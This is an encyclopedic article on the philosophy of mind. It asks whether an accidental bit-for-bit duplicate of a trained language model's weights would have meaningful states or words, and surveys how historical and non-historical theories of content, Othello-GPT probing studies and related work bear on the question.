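# Swampman-style language models with trained weights but no training history

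## What is a chance duplicate of a trained model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write answers by repeating this computation, adding one piece of text each time. The results depend on the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how its neural network turns input into output.

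Swampman-style language models are imaginary models whose weights exactly match those of a trained model but arose by accident. The name comes from a 1987 thought experiment in which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an accidental replica of himself. Philosophers use such cases to test theories of how thoughts and words come to be about things, many of which appeal to the past. In the model version, the *trained original* got its weights from training, and the *chance duplicate* has exactly the same weights but no causal link to the original. The puzzle is whether the duplicate's states and words are about anything. This question also bears on some ordinary practices, because developers copy weights, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and train models on text that other models wrote.

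### Weights and training

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish. The training program then works through a very large body of text. At each position the model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the program checks this against the token that actually stands there. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69. The program calculates how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

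new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The predictions improve over many such steps. Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, which changes the weights again.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection, with low loss in the place of survival. The paper acknowledges that mutations are random, whereas training pushes each weight towards lower loss, but it argues that this difference doesn't matter to theories that derive content from selection. Whether or not the comparison holds, a trained model's weights have the values they do because of the text in its training data.

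### Content and error

Content is what a state or word is about, and it is what allows the state or word to be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses a crumpled piece of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The brain state that does the representing is the *vehicle*, the paper is its target, and the content is *cat*. The person is mistaken because the paper is not a cat. If the content had been only *something moving over there*, there would have been no mistake. A state therefore needs content to be wrong, and many philosophers also hold that a state that could never be wrong does not represent anything.

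Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely, for any internal encoding of data that a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that such an encoding does not yet amount to content, drawing on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that a certain pattern of activation occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally, in bad light, when a horse is. The correlation does not settle whether the pattern stands for *dog*, and was wrong about the horse, or for *dog, or horse in bad light*, and was right both times. Something else has to settle this, and *historical theories* appeal at least partly to how the state, or the system that has it, came about. A creature without a past is therefore a problem for them.

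### Swampman and the rabbits

Donald Davidson told the Swampman story in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), an essay on how people can know what they think if facts outside their heads help determine it. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. Swampman leaves the swamp and moves into Davidson's house. He seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greet them in English and write philosophy, and nobody notices anything wrong.

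Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met anyone before, and he cannot remember the house. When he makes the sound "house", he does not mean what Davidson means by it, since he never learned the sound in circumstances that could have given it that meaning, or any meaning. "I don't see how my replica can be said to mean anything", Davidson writes, and he says the same about its having thoughts. He adds in a footnote that he is not claiming an accidental or artificial object could never think. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history with the things he seems to talk about. The same footnote credits Stephen Stich with a very similar example.

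The verdict rests on a view that Davidson held on other grounds. He thought that people's causal interactions with the things around them connect their words and thoughts to the world. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, causes someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". A person can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, but language and thought as a whole must rest on some causal connections of this kind. Davidson compares this to sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but only a burn caused by the sun is sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Swampman as a potential objection to Davidson's own theory, but in the essay Davidson uses Swampman as an illustration and accepts the consequences.

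Accidental duplicates had already appeared in a dispute about biology. Larry Wright had proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. On this account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why there are hearts. Christopher Boorse attacked the proposal in an article of January 1976, and Grim replied to him in *Further Notes on Functions* (1977). According to the encyclopedia, Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that comes together by accident. Their hearts would pump, but the pumping would not explain how the hearts got there. Boorse claimed that we could ascribe functions to the rabbits' parts anyway, so Wright's historical account had to be wrong. Davidson considered much the same sort of creature but kept his own historical theory.

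*Teleosemantics* connects Boorse's argument about functions to Davidson's argument about meaning. This family of theories derives content from functions, usually ones that past selection conferred. If Swampman's brain has no such functions, its states have no such content. The emphasis has since shifted from learning to evolution. Davidson stressed that Swampman had never learned anything, whereas *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work on whether AI systems have content, introduces Swampman as a creature without an evolutionary history. These histories are distinct in people, since a newborn baby has a long evolutionary past but has learned very little. For a language model, training is the closest equivalent to both, and the chance duplicate has never been trained.

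### From the swamp to a file

Suppose a faulty storage device fills with random bits that happen to match, bit for bit, the weights file of a trained model. Nobody copied the original file, and no training run produced the new one. A model loaded from the new file would still answer every prompt as the original does, provided that both run on the same software and hardware with the same settings for any random choices.

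Writers on AI have used Swampman before, though for a somewhat different purpose. Landau and Keren apply the case to *trained* models, which lack an evolutionary history, and ask whether learning, design and successful use could make up for that. *Understanding AI* (2024) groups Swampman with two other thought experiments: Ned Block's Blockhead, a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation, and John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. The paper calls such systems "semantic zombies", meaning that they behave as if they had contentful states but have none, and discusses whether language models are among them.

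The chance duplicate raises a narrower question. It carries out the same computation as the trained original, whereas Blockhead's inner workings are quite unlike those of the people it imitates. The duplicate has also learned nothing that could make up for its missing past, so if it differs from the original in content, the difference has to come from their origins. The question presupposes that the original has content. Someone who regards all language models as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that string words together without meaning, will not think that the duplicate lacks anything the original has.

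A model's weights are a finite string of bits, so a duplicate can be checked exactly. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can compare two such files in full, though the comparison cannot show which file came from training. In Davidson's thought experiment, the reader has to accept that Swampman is like Davidson, and the likeness starts to fade once Swampman has experiences of his own. Matching weights files continue to match as the models are used, because answering prompts does not normally alter the weights.

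A stored file has an origin, but the string of bits it contains, considered as a pattern, does not, just as the number seven does not. A historical theory that treats the trained original and the chance duplicate differently therefore distinguishes between two physical files that contain the same string.

A language model also has no body and hardly any biography. As the encyclopedia notes, Swampman indisputably cannot remember Davidson's life, and Davidson's wife and house are not his. These failings make it harder to see what else, if anything, he lacks. A language model has few such personal ties, but if a user asked the duplicate who trained it, it might well name the company that trained the original, and that answer, if it meant anything, would be false. The case for Swampman having mental states also rests partly on the idea that he would surely see colours, and that seeing red already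 involves its *seeming* to him that something is red. Far fewer people would start by assuming that a file of weights has such experiences.

Swampman works as soon as he forms, but a weights file does nothing until someone loads it into a program that arranges the numbers into a network. The model also needs a table that converts text into numbers and back. People wrote the program, and the table has a history too. In the simplest version of the case, only the weights arise by chance, though a stricter version would have the program and the table arise by chance as well.

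The encyclopedia's account of Swampman states that no machine copied him from Davidson. An account of a model likewise needs to state how its weights arose, because weights can arise in four ways.

| Origin of the weights | How the numbers came about | Same weights as the trained original? | Causal link to the original's training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Many small adjustments that lowered the loss on text | It is the original | Direct |
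| Arisen by chance | Accident | Yes, bit for bit | None |
| Copied from a trained model | A machine read the original file and wrote the same bits elsewhere | Yes, bit for bit | Through the original file |
| Derived by distillation or generation | Training on a trained model's outputs (*distillation*) or on *synthetic text*, which a model or other program wrote | No, as a rule | Through those outputs or that text |

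A chance duplicate of a trained model and an ordinary copy of it contain the same bits and differ only in ancestry. A distilled model descends from the trained model, as the copy does, but contains different bits. If only internal organisation matters, the duplicate and the copy belong in the same category, whereas if only ancestry matters, the copy may be closer to the distilled model than to the duplicate.

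### Internal states, words and assertions

The claim that the duplicate "represents nothing" can be about its internal states, the words it outputs or its acts of assertion, and it could be true of some of these but not others.

When a model processes a prompt, the weights and the prompt together produce patterns of activation, which are the parts of the model most likely to carry content. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that models build internal representations as they learn to predict text, such as representations of the state of a game board. The activation patterns exist only while the model is processing a prompt, so a file of weights stored on a disk has none.

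Output words raise a separate issue, because a word may get its meaning from a language rather than from the state of whatever produced it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) defends a view of this sort. It argues that a model's words may refer to things even if the model has no beliefs about them or experience of them, because the strings in its training text have histories that connect them to those things. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a doubt about such views, which it traces to a 2021 paper by Butlin. The doubt is that predicting a missing word is a task within language, and may not give a model's outputs any function that concerns the world. Both arguments are about what training on text can supply. Neither, as it stands, shows that the chance duplicate's words have meaning, because no text was used to make it.

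A speaker asserts a sentence by putting it forward as true and taking responsibility for it. The sentences in a grammar exercise have meanings, but nobody asserts them. A model's output could likewise be meaningful without the model asserting anything. A person who reads the duplicate's answer aloud and vouches for it makes their own assertion, wherever the weights came from.

### A different history and no history

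Swampman is easy to confuse with an older thought experiment, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth (1975). Putnam imagined a planet where a lookalike liquid, which Davidson calls "twater", replaces water. A person there is physically just like someone on Earth. Both people say "water", but they refer to different things because they learned the word around different liquids.

We can extend Putnam's case to language models. Suppose people on both planets wrote the same texts, letter for letter. The same training program, starting from the same random numbers, would produce the same weights from either collection. If a model's words inherit their reference from its training text, the Earth model's word "water" refers to water and its twin's refers to twater. A chance duplicate with those weights has no connection with either planet, so a theory that relies on history alone gives no reason to assign the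 duplicate's word "water" to one liquid over the other.

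## Which contents do historical theories deny the duplicate?

Historical theories all make content depend on the past, but on different parts of it. Davidson's theory relies on a speaker's past dealings with things, Saul Kripke's account of names relies on how one user takes a name over from another, and teleosemantics relies on selection. The chance duplicate has none of these histories, so it should have no content on any of these theories. It is harder to say how much less content it has than the trained original, because on some of these theories the original has very little.

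Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), and Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, judge an accidental language model directly. Davidson, Kripke, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander developed their theories for people and animals, so the verdicts on the duplicate attributed to them here are inferred from their writing.

### A network trained on Othello

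A small network is easier to think about than a chatbot. Othello is a two-player board game played on 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs, so working out the colour of a square after twenty moves requires tracking all the flips.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such transcripts. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a summary of the experiment on a discussion forum, reports that the trained network almost always made legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that try to predict some fact from a network's activations. One probe for each of the 64 squares classified it as black, white or empty. The probes' error rate was 26.2%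 on a network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained network.

A low error rate shows that the board can be recovered from the activations, but the network might not use that information. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the activations for a position until the probes decoded a slightly different one. The moves that the network then predicted matched the altered board.

These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only weight the activations and add them up, performed close to random. Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work if the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, with "mine", "yours" and "empty" in place of black, white and empty. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that when Nanda's group switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit. *Revisiting the Othello World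 Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported accuracies of up to 99% in a test of "unsupervised grounding".

Suppose a file of random numbers happens to match the weights of the trained Othello-GPT. Its activations would be the same as the trained network's, so the same probes would have an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for ordinary random weights. The interventions would also work on it. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the pattern that a probe reads as "this square is mine" is about a board when it occurs in the duplicate.

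The weights don't determine which square "d3" names either. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged, and any legal game is still legal if each square swaps names with the one opposite. A transcript that begins on d3 therefore describes a legal game whether "d3" names the usual square or the one that players call e6. The people who wrote the trained original's transcripts had a convention about which square was which. No such convention affected the duplicate's weights, though in the simplest version of the case, the table that translates the network's numbers into square names still has a human history.

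### Dealings with things

Davidson holds that language and thought as a whole must rest on causal interaction with things. This requirement is a problem even for the trained original, because a model trained on text alone has encountered only text.

If Davidson's condition requires first-hand contact with things, the trained original fails it just as the duplicate does. If links through other people's words are enough, the trained original has many of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, defend such links by pointing out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, instruments and other people. They acknowledge that a language model depends on such intermediaries for everything, which no animal does.

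Davidson's later work makes the more demanding reading more likely. He came to think that meaning arises in a triangle of speaker, interpreter and a world that both can point to. Wheeler notes that a language model has no such access to the world, and suggests that training on people's posts supplies a statistical substitute for the interpreter. The duplicate lacks even this substitute, so Davidson's theory implies that its words mean nothing, as he concluded about Swampman's. It is much less clear whether the trained original's words mean anything on his theory.

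### How a name passes from user to user

Kripke's account of names requires far less of the individual user. Someone names a thing, other people pick up the name, and later uses refer to that thing because a causal chain leads back to it. A person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. But Kripke requires that speakers intend to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Without this requirement, someone who named a dog after Castro would refer to the Cuban leader whenever they called the dog.

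Language models may not have intentions, but Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), which Wheeler quotes at length, that a model's design can replace the intention to keep a word's reference the same. Developers build models to learn words from text and keep using them as that text does, which preserves the reference. The trained original's "Einstein" then refers to Einstein because the training text contained uses of the name that lead back to him. The duplicate may have the same design, but it was never trained on any text, so no chain of uses connects its weights to Einstein. On Koch's argument, the duplicate's names therefore refer to nothing, though this too is an inference from the theory.

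Wheeler doesn't think the chain reaches the trained original either. In his view, training uses posts only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences that somebody meant, much as a researcher could count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without caring what Kant was claiming. He traces the model's reference to its designers instead. The "70.3 F" on a thermostat can be true, although the thermostat intends nothing, because somebody designed it to show the temperature. An automatic email from a bank can refer to one particular Samuel even when no employee has him in mind. A language model's sentences are likewise true or false because its designers set out to make something that gives true answers, and succeeded.

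Wheeler's positive proposal is stronger than his case against Koch. That case relies partly on what ChatGPT told him about its own workings, which is poor evidence of what training does. His comparison with counting "and" also overlooks that a model must become sensitive to the kinds of context in which a name appears to predict the name well. The underlying disagreement between Koch and Wheeler is whether continuing a pattern of use is enough, or whether the user has to take the earlier uses *as* uses of a name.

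Koch and Wheeler's disagreement makes no difference to the duplicate, because its words lack meaning on both accounts. Wheeler writes that an accidental duplicate of a model, "not trained on intentional postings by agents, would not be providing truths", and compares it to marks on a beach that happen to look like writing. He gives designers the main role, but he agrees with Koch that a model's words have meaning only because people meant something by the posts. The duplicate was not trained on any posts, and no designer produced its weights.

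A third account of names comes from Gareth Evans, and Jumbly Grindrod applies it to language models in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. For Evans, each name belongs to a practice with a shared stock of information. Some people, the producers, deal with the named thing directly and can update the stock. Everyone else is a consumer who only draws on it, as we all do now with "Aristotle". Evans required users to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops that requirement and argues that language models are consumers, never producers.

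On a historical theory, the information associated with the name "Aristotle" is about Aristotle because people who dealt with him started the practice of using the name and others carried it on. Accuracy alone can't make the information about him, since some of the information in such a practice can be false of the thing it concerns. The duplicate would answer every question about Aristotle as the trained original does, but it drew nothing from that practice, so the theory implies that it isn't a consumer of the name.

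### Functions from learning and selection

Dretske, Millikan, Papineau and Neander set out to explain how internal states, such as the activations in Othello-GPT, come to be about things. They especially want to explain how a state can be wrong, and functions help because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because glands of this type were selected for doing so.

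Dretske begins with indicators, states that reliably occur when some condition holds. Tree rings indicate a tree's age but don't represent it, because nothing would count as the rings being wrong about it. An indicator comes to represent something when learning recruits it to control behaviour *because of* what it indicates. In Othello-GPT, an activation pattern occurs when a square holds one of the current player's discs, and later layers use this pattern to predict a legal move. Training developed that use because the pattern indicated what was on the square. This doesn't quite fit Dretske's theory, which starts with an existing indicator, whereas training shapes the indicator and its use together. Still, the trained network's pattern is plausibly about the square.

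Whenever somebody enters a transcript, the duplicate's pattern matches the square just as well and affects the predicted moves in the same way. But the match doesn't explain why the pattern has this effect. The duplicate therefore has an indicator that was never recruited, and Dretske's theory implies that its pattern doesn't represent the square.

Millikan distinguishes the producer that makes a state from the consumer that responds to it. These can be parts of a system or animals that signal to each other, and they are unrelated to Evans's producers and consumers of names. When a honeybee dances, the dancer is the producer and the bees that watch are the consumers. The dance represents where the nectar is because, in the past, the watching bees found nectar when the dance corresponded to its location. In general, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its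 job in the way that explains its past successes. Papineau also ties content to successful use, and he accepted learning as a source of functions.

We can treat the earlier layers of Othello-GPT as a producer and the later ones as a consumer. During training, the later layers predicted moves successfully because the patterns they received corresponded to the board, so under teleosemantics the patterns represent the board. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics requires both the right kind of selectional history and the right kind of downstream use. The duplicate uses the patterns in the same way because it has the same layers and connections, but it has no selectional history, so under teleosemantics its patterns don't represent the board.

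The difference is clearest when the network makes a mistake. Suppose that late in a game the trained network activates the pattern for "mine" when the square holds an opponent's disc, and then predicts an illegal move. It has misrepresented the square. The duplicate would do the same given the same transcript, but nothing in its past gives its later layers the function of predicting legal moves, so we could just as well say that it plays a slightly different game without error.

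Neander's theory is about what produces a state, while Millikan's is about what the state is used for. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents the environmental feature it has the function of responding to. When a frog snaps at a fly, Millikan's approach suggests that the frog's brain state represents food, while Neander's suggests something more like a small, dark, moving thing. Neander's theory makes Othello-GPT harder to interpret, because the network only ever receives sequences of tokens. The pattern for "mine" might have the function of responding to discs on a square, or only to certain sequences of moves. The duplicate's pattern has neither function.

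In physiology, Neander defines the function of an organ as what organs of its type did to help the organism's ancestors reproduce, which caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produced them. A trained network has no genotype and no ancestors in this sense. Landau and Keren expect theories based *solely* on evolutionary history to have difficulty with language models. Such a theory denies content to both the trained original and the duplicate.

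Many teleosemanticists accept kinds of selection besides natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the spread of ideas from person to person (Millikan), learning (Papineau) and conditioning (Dretske). Justin Garson would also include processes in which some items last longer than others, even if the items aren't copied. Training is not an obvious example of any of these, because it gradually adjusts a single network rather than selecting among several. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that lowering the loss can take the place of survival. If so, the trained original has functions and the duplicate has none, because the duplicate's weights never helped lower a loss.

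### Text, beliefs or the world?

Even if training does give a model's states functions, those functions might concern only text. If the trained original's states were all about word patterns, the original would have no content about boards or cities either, so the duplicate would not differ from it in that respect.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in an appropriate causal-informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The informational condition is easier for a language model to meet. People who perceive and act in the world write the training text, so it carries information about the world, and training passes some of that information to the model.

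Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest two ways of meeting the selection condition. One is fine-tuning, the further training in which developers adjust a chatbot to give helpful, harmless and factually accurate answers. Some internal states persist through this stage because they help the model give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. The model doesn't have to be right every time. When it produces a made-up answer, the states behind that answer have failed to do what they were selected for, which is what misrepresentation requires.

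The other way, which Coelho Mollo and Millière propose more tentatively, is pre-training, the initial stage in which the model learns only to predict the next token. People can describe any situation in a huge number of ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. Othello-GPT is their clearest example. Its board patterns developed because they helped it predict legal moves across many games. But games have fixed rules and few pieces, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work for ordinary text only in limited domains.

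Grindrod doubts that either stage is enough. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. The model could become very good at predicting that language, so success at prediction cannot by itself give a model functions that concern the world. This is right, but facts about the world help to explain which English words follow which, and that isn't true of the artificial language. Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning, a marginal procedure that isn't the reason language models are so impressive, should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in a revised version of their preprint that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have contentful states and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any.

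*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, also applies teleosemantics to language models but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together. On its account, fine-tuning then shifts the activations towards representing human beliefs, as found in texts and in people's annotations of the model's outputs.

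Widespread mistakes help to distinguish this position from Coelho Mollo and Millière's. If most texts on a subject repeat the same falsehood, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model has to predict the falsehood to predict those texts well. Pre-training then favours states that follow the texts rather than the facts. If the people who rate the model's answers also believe the falsehood, fine-tuning favours it too. On subjects where people are right, a state that tracks the facts behaves the same way as one that tracks people's beliefs, so it is hard to say which one training selected for. This supports the ICML paper's view of much ordinary knowledge.

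The argument has less force when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. Some internal states in such a model persist because they help it choose actions that bring about a particular result in the physical world. Othello falls between these cases. The board position determines which moves can come next, so a pattern that tracks the board also tracks which tokens can follow which.

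Human raters raise another problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, teleosemantics is supposed to explain how content arises in the first place, so the selection it relies on must be non-intentional. Raters understand the answers they judge. If their understanding is needed to connect the model to the world, the model's content derives from theirs, and the fine-tuning argument starts to resemble Wheeler's appeal to designers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a link to things themselves is what matters here, but maintains that nobody has yet solved the problem.

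If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, some of the trained original's states are about things such as boards and cities, and none of the duplicate's are. If the ICML paper is right, the duplicate lacks only content about word statistics and people's beliefs. It would lack that content completely because no body of text had any part in producing its weights, even though they fit the statistics of a particular one extremely well.

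### Identical weights with different contents

In their revised preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the chance duplicate a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. They conclude that its states are not about anything. They argue that these states have no causal-informational relations to the world, at least at the moment of creation. The states also have no functions, in their view, because neither selection nor learning produced them, so there is no objective basis for calling some of the model's outputs correct and others incorrect.

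The point about functions is the stronger of these. If somebody enters the transcript of a real game into the Othello duplicate, its activations will depend on how the players moved, and in an ordinary sense they will carry information about that game. Coelho Mollo and Millière's phrase "at least at the moment of creation" leaves room for this. Entering a transcript doesn't change the fact that the patterns are there by accident. (Whether longer use or further training could give them functions is a separate matter.)

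An anonymous referee suggested a variant that Coelho Mollo and Millière call "Lucky Pre-Training". One model goes through both pre-training and fine-tuning. Another goes through only pre-training but, by coincidence, ends up with identical weights. On their view, the second model has a learning history, so it can have whatever content pre-training can provide, but the states that got their content from fine-tuning in the first model have no content in the second.

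Two identical files can therefore share some contents and differ in others. Suppose a model's states for chess positions got their functions in pre-training, and its states for medical facts got theirs in fine-tuning. The chance duplicate would represent neither chess positions nor medical facts. The luckily pre-trained model would represent chess positions but not medical facts, although it would give the same medical advice as the original.

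### Words with a lineage

Even if a language model's internal states have no meaning, its words might. Grindrod thinks the case for content in the internal states fails, but he uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that the model's output words have meaning.

For Millikan, words and grammatical forms are conventions that people keep reproducing because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. She calls this usefulness a stabilising function. The function of declarative sentences, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence gets this function from its lineage, so it keeps the function even if it fails to produce a true belief, and no particular mental state has to accompany it. It also has truth conditions, because declarative sentences perform their function by corresponding to states of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar.

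On Grindrod's reading, a word has meaning on a given occasion if its stabilising function helps explain why it appears there. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand doesn't meet this condition, because the function of the words played no part in the ant's path. Grindrod argues that a trained language model does meet it, because its training text records people using words for particular purposes, and the model becomes sensitive to whatever led people to choose those words. By contrast, he suggests that the statistics of a bigram model, which picks each word based only on the word before it, are too shallow to capture why people used the words they did. He grants that the explanation works quite differently in a language model and in a person.

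Grindrod's account implies that the duplicate, like the ant, produces nothing meaningful. When the duplicate writes "Paris", the word's usefulness to speakers of French or English doesn't help explain why its weights led to that word. In the simplest version of the case, people did make the table that turns the model's numbers into text, and "Paris" is in the table because people use the word, so the string on the screen comes from human use. But a bigram model also gets its strings from people, and Grindrod still doesn't count its outputs as meaningful. For him, meaning depends on why the word turns up on this occasion, and in the duplicate's case that is an accident.

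The word can still look meaningful to a reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that people may impose a meaning from outside on accidental texts in general. Someone who reads the duplicate's answer as English would learn that Paris is the capital of France, just as they could from the ant's tracks.

### What the duplicate keeps

On all of these theories, the duplicate has the same formal structure as the trained original, including its layers, activations and geometry. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, then asked it for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its internal arrangement of colour words resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. A chance duplicate of GPT-3 would have the same arrangement, but on a historical theory this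 resemblance isn't enough to make the duplicate's states about colours.

The duplicate also keeps its dispositions, so it would give the same answers and get the same scores on every test. Some of this performance may be more than mimicry. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent in matters that concern the world, at least where understanding is at issue, without having states directed at the world. The argument is about trained models, but it implies that the duplicate's lack of world-directed states would not by itself show that it understands nothing.

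Finally, the duplicate keeps any narrow content that the trained original has, because exact duplicates share narrow content by definition. Teleological theories are usually theories of reference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their proponents tend to accept that physical replicas can refer to different things. It adds that someone can hold such a theory and still find a use for narrow content. In Othello-GPT, the narrow content of the pattern for "mine" might be its role in making some moves more probable and others less. That role would be the same on the ordinary board and on the board rotated 180 degrees, so it would not pick out a particular square. The duplicate would therefore keep this narrow content, but the content could not be true or false of an actual game.

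The verdicts differ most in what they allow the trained original.

| Theory | What content depends on | Trained original | Chance duplicate | Basis of the verdict on the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Causal dealings with things | Little or none, unless links through text are enough | No meaning or thought | Derived |
| Kripke, as applied by Koch | A chain of uses, continued through the model's design | Names refer | Names do not refer | Derived |
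| Designers' intentions | Successful design, using posts that people meant | Sentences are true or false | Provides no truths | Stated by Wheeler |
| Evans, as adapted by Grindrod | Drawing on a shared naming practice | Uses names as a consumer | Takes no part in the practice | Derived |
| Dretske | Recruitment of an indicator by learning | Board patterns are about squares | Indicators that nothing recruited | Derived |
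| Millikan and Papineau, on internal states | Past success of the parts that use a state | Board patterns are about the board, if training counts as selection | No content and no errors | Derived |
| Neander | The function of responding to a feature | None if only evolution counts; otherwise about squares or sequences of moves | No content | Derived |
| Two conditions for content about the world | Information, and selection for carrying it | Some states are about the world | No content at the moment of creation | Stated by Coelho Mollo and Millière |
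| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Selection history | About word statistics and, after fine-tuning, human beliefs | Neither kind of content | Derived |
| Millikan on language, as applied by Grindrod | A word's function helps to explain why it appears | Output words have meaning | Output words are like the ant's tracks | Derived |

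## What do theories without a history requirement say?

Some theories of content appeal to how a system is organised, what it does or would do, or how well an interpreter can make sense of it, rather than to its past. The chance duplicate has the same organisation as the trained original and would behave in the same way, so on these theories both models should have the same content, or both should have none, as long as they run in the same surroundings. The theories' defenders wrote about people, animals, trained models or Swampman, so the conclusions below about the duplicate are inferences from their theories.

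### Roles inside the system

A functional-role theory identifies a state's content with what causes the state, which other states it leads to, and what it makes the system do. For example, the belief that it is raining is the state that results from seeing rain, leads to the belief that the streets are wet, and makes people who want to stay dry pick up an umbrella.

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) applies a related idea to language models. It uses "inferential semantics" for the part of meaning that concerns relations between pieces of text. Søgaard holds that a model has inferential semantics if it has a broad internal map of how concepts are related, which lets it infer, for instance, that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. The duplicate has the same map as the original. Søgaard also points out that a model's possible random starting weights form an astronomically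 large space. People who think that language models understand language need only suppose that some settings in this space have that capacity and that a model benefits from stumbling on one, not that models taught themselves to understand. The chance duplicate starts at such a setting.

Role theories can also distinguish between models with the same history. Søgaard imagines two models that learned from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door". One relies on the association between "slams" and "door", the other on an association between "Benny" and "door". The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both have the same causal connection to the people who wrote the text.

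The main problem for role theories is that a pattern's role can fail to determine what the pattern refers to. In Othello-GPT, for example, the pattern for "mine" would have the same role on a rotated board. A role theorist can respond by including outside causes and effects in the role. For a text-only model, these pass through the people who type the prompts and read the answers, so the content depends partly on where the model is running.

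### Matching structures and the tasks they serve

A map represents a city partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. This kind of match is called a *structural correspondence*. It pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the connections among the cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of route-planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

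Language models contain similar matches. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared three models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional coordinate system for colours. The match was modest but statistically significant. In other models, Gurnee and Tegmark found dimensions of activity that follow the order of historical events. A duplicate of any of these models would match the colours or events equally well.

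The duplicate would have content if content required only a match between relations inside a system and relations outside it, but such matches are too easy to find. Williams imagines a frog's brain in which distances between patterns of neural activity happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, though the frog plainly isn't representing asteroids. He therefore follows the common view that a system must *exploit* the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success at some task must depend on how closely those relations match the outside ones.

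The duplicate is as sensitive to its internal relations as the original is. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose work Williams discusses, studied how language models name capital cities. In certain layers, a model adds a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its activations, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector during other prompts, the answer changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. These results concern what the weights do now, so they would be the same for a duplicate.

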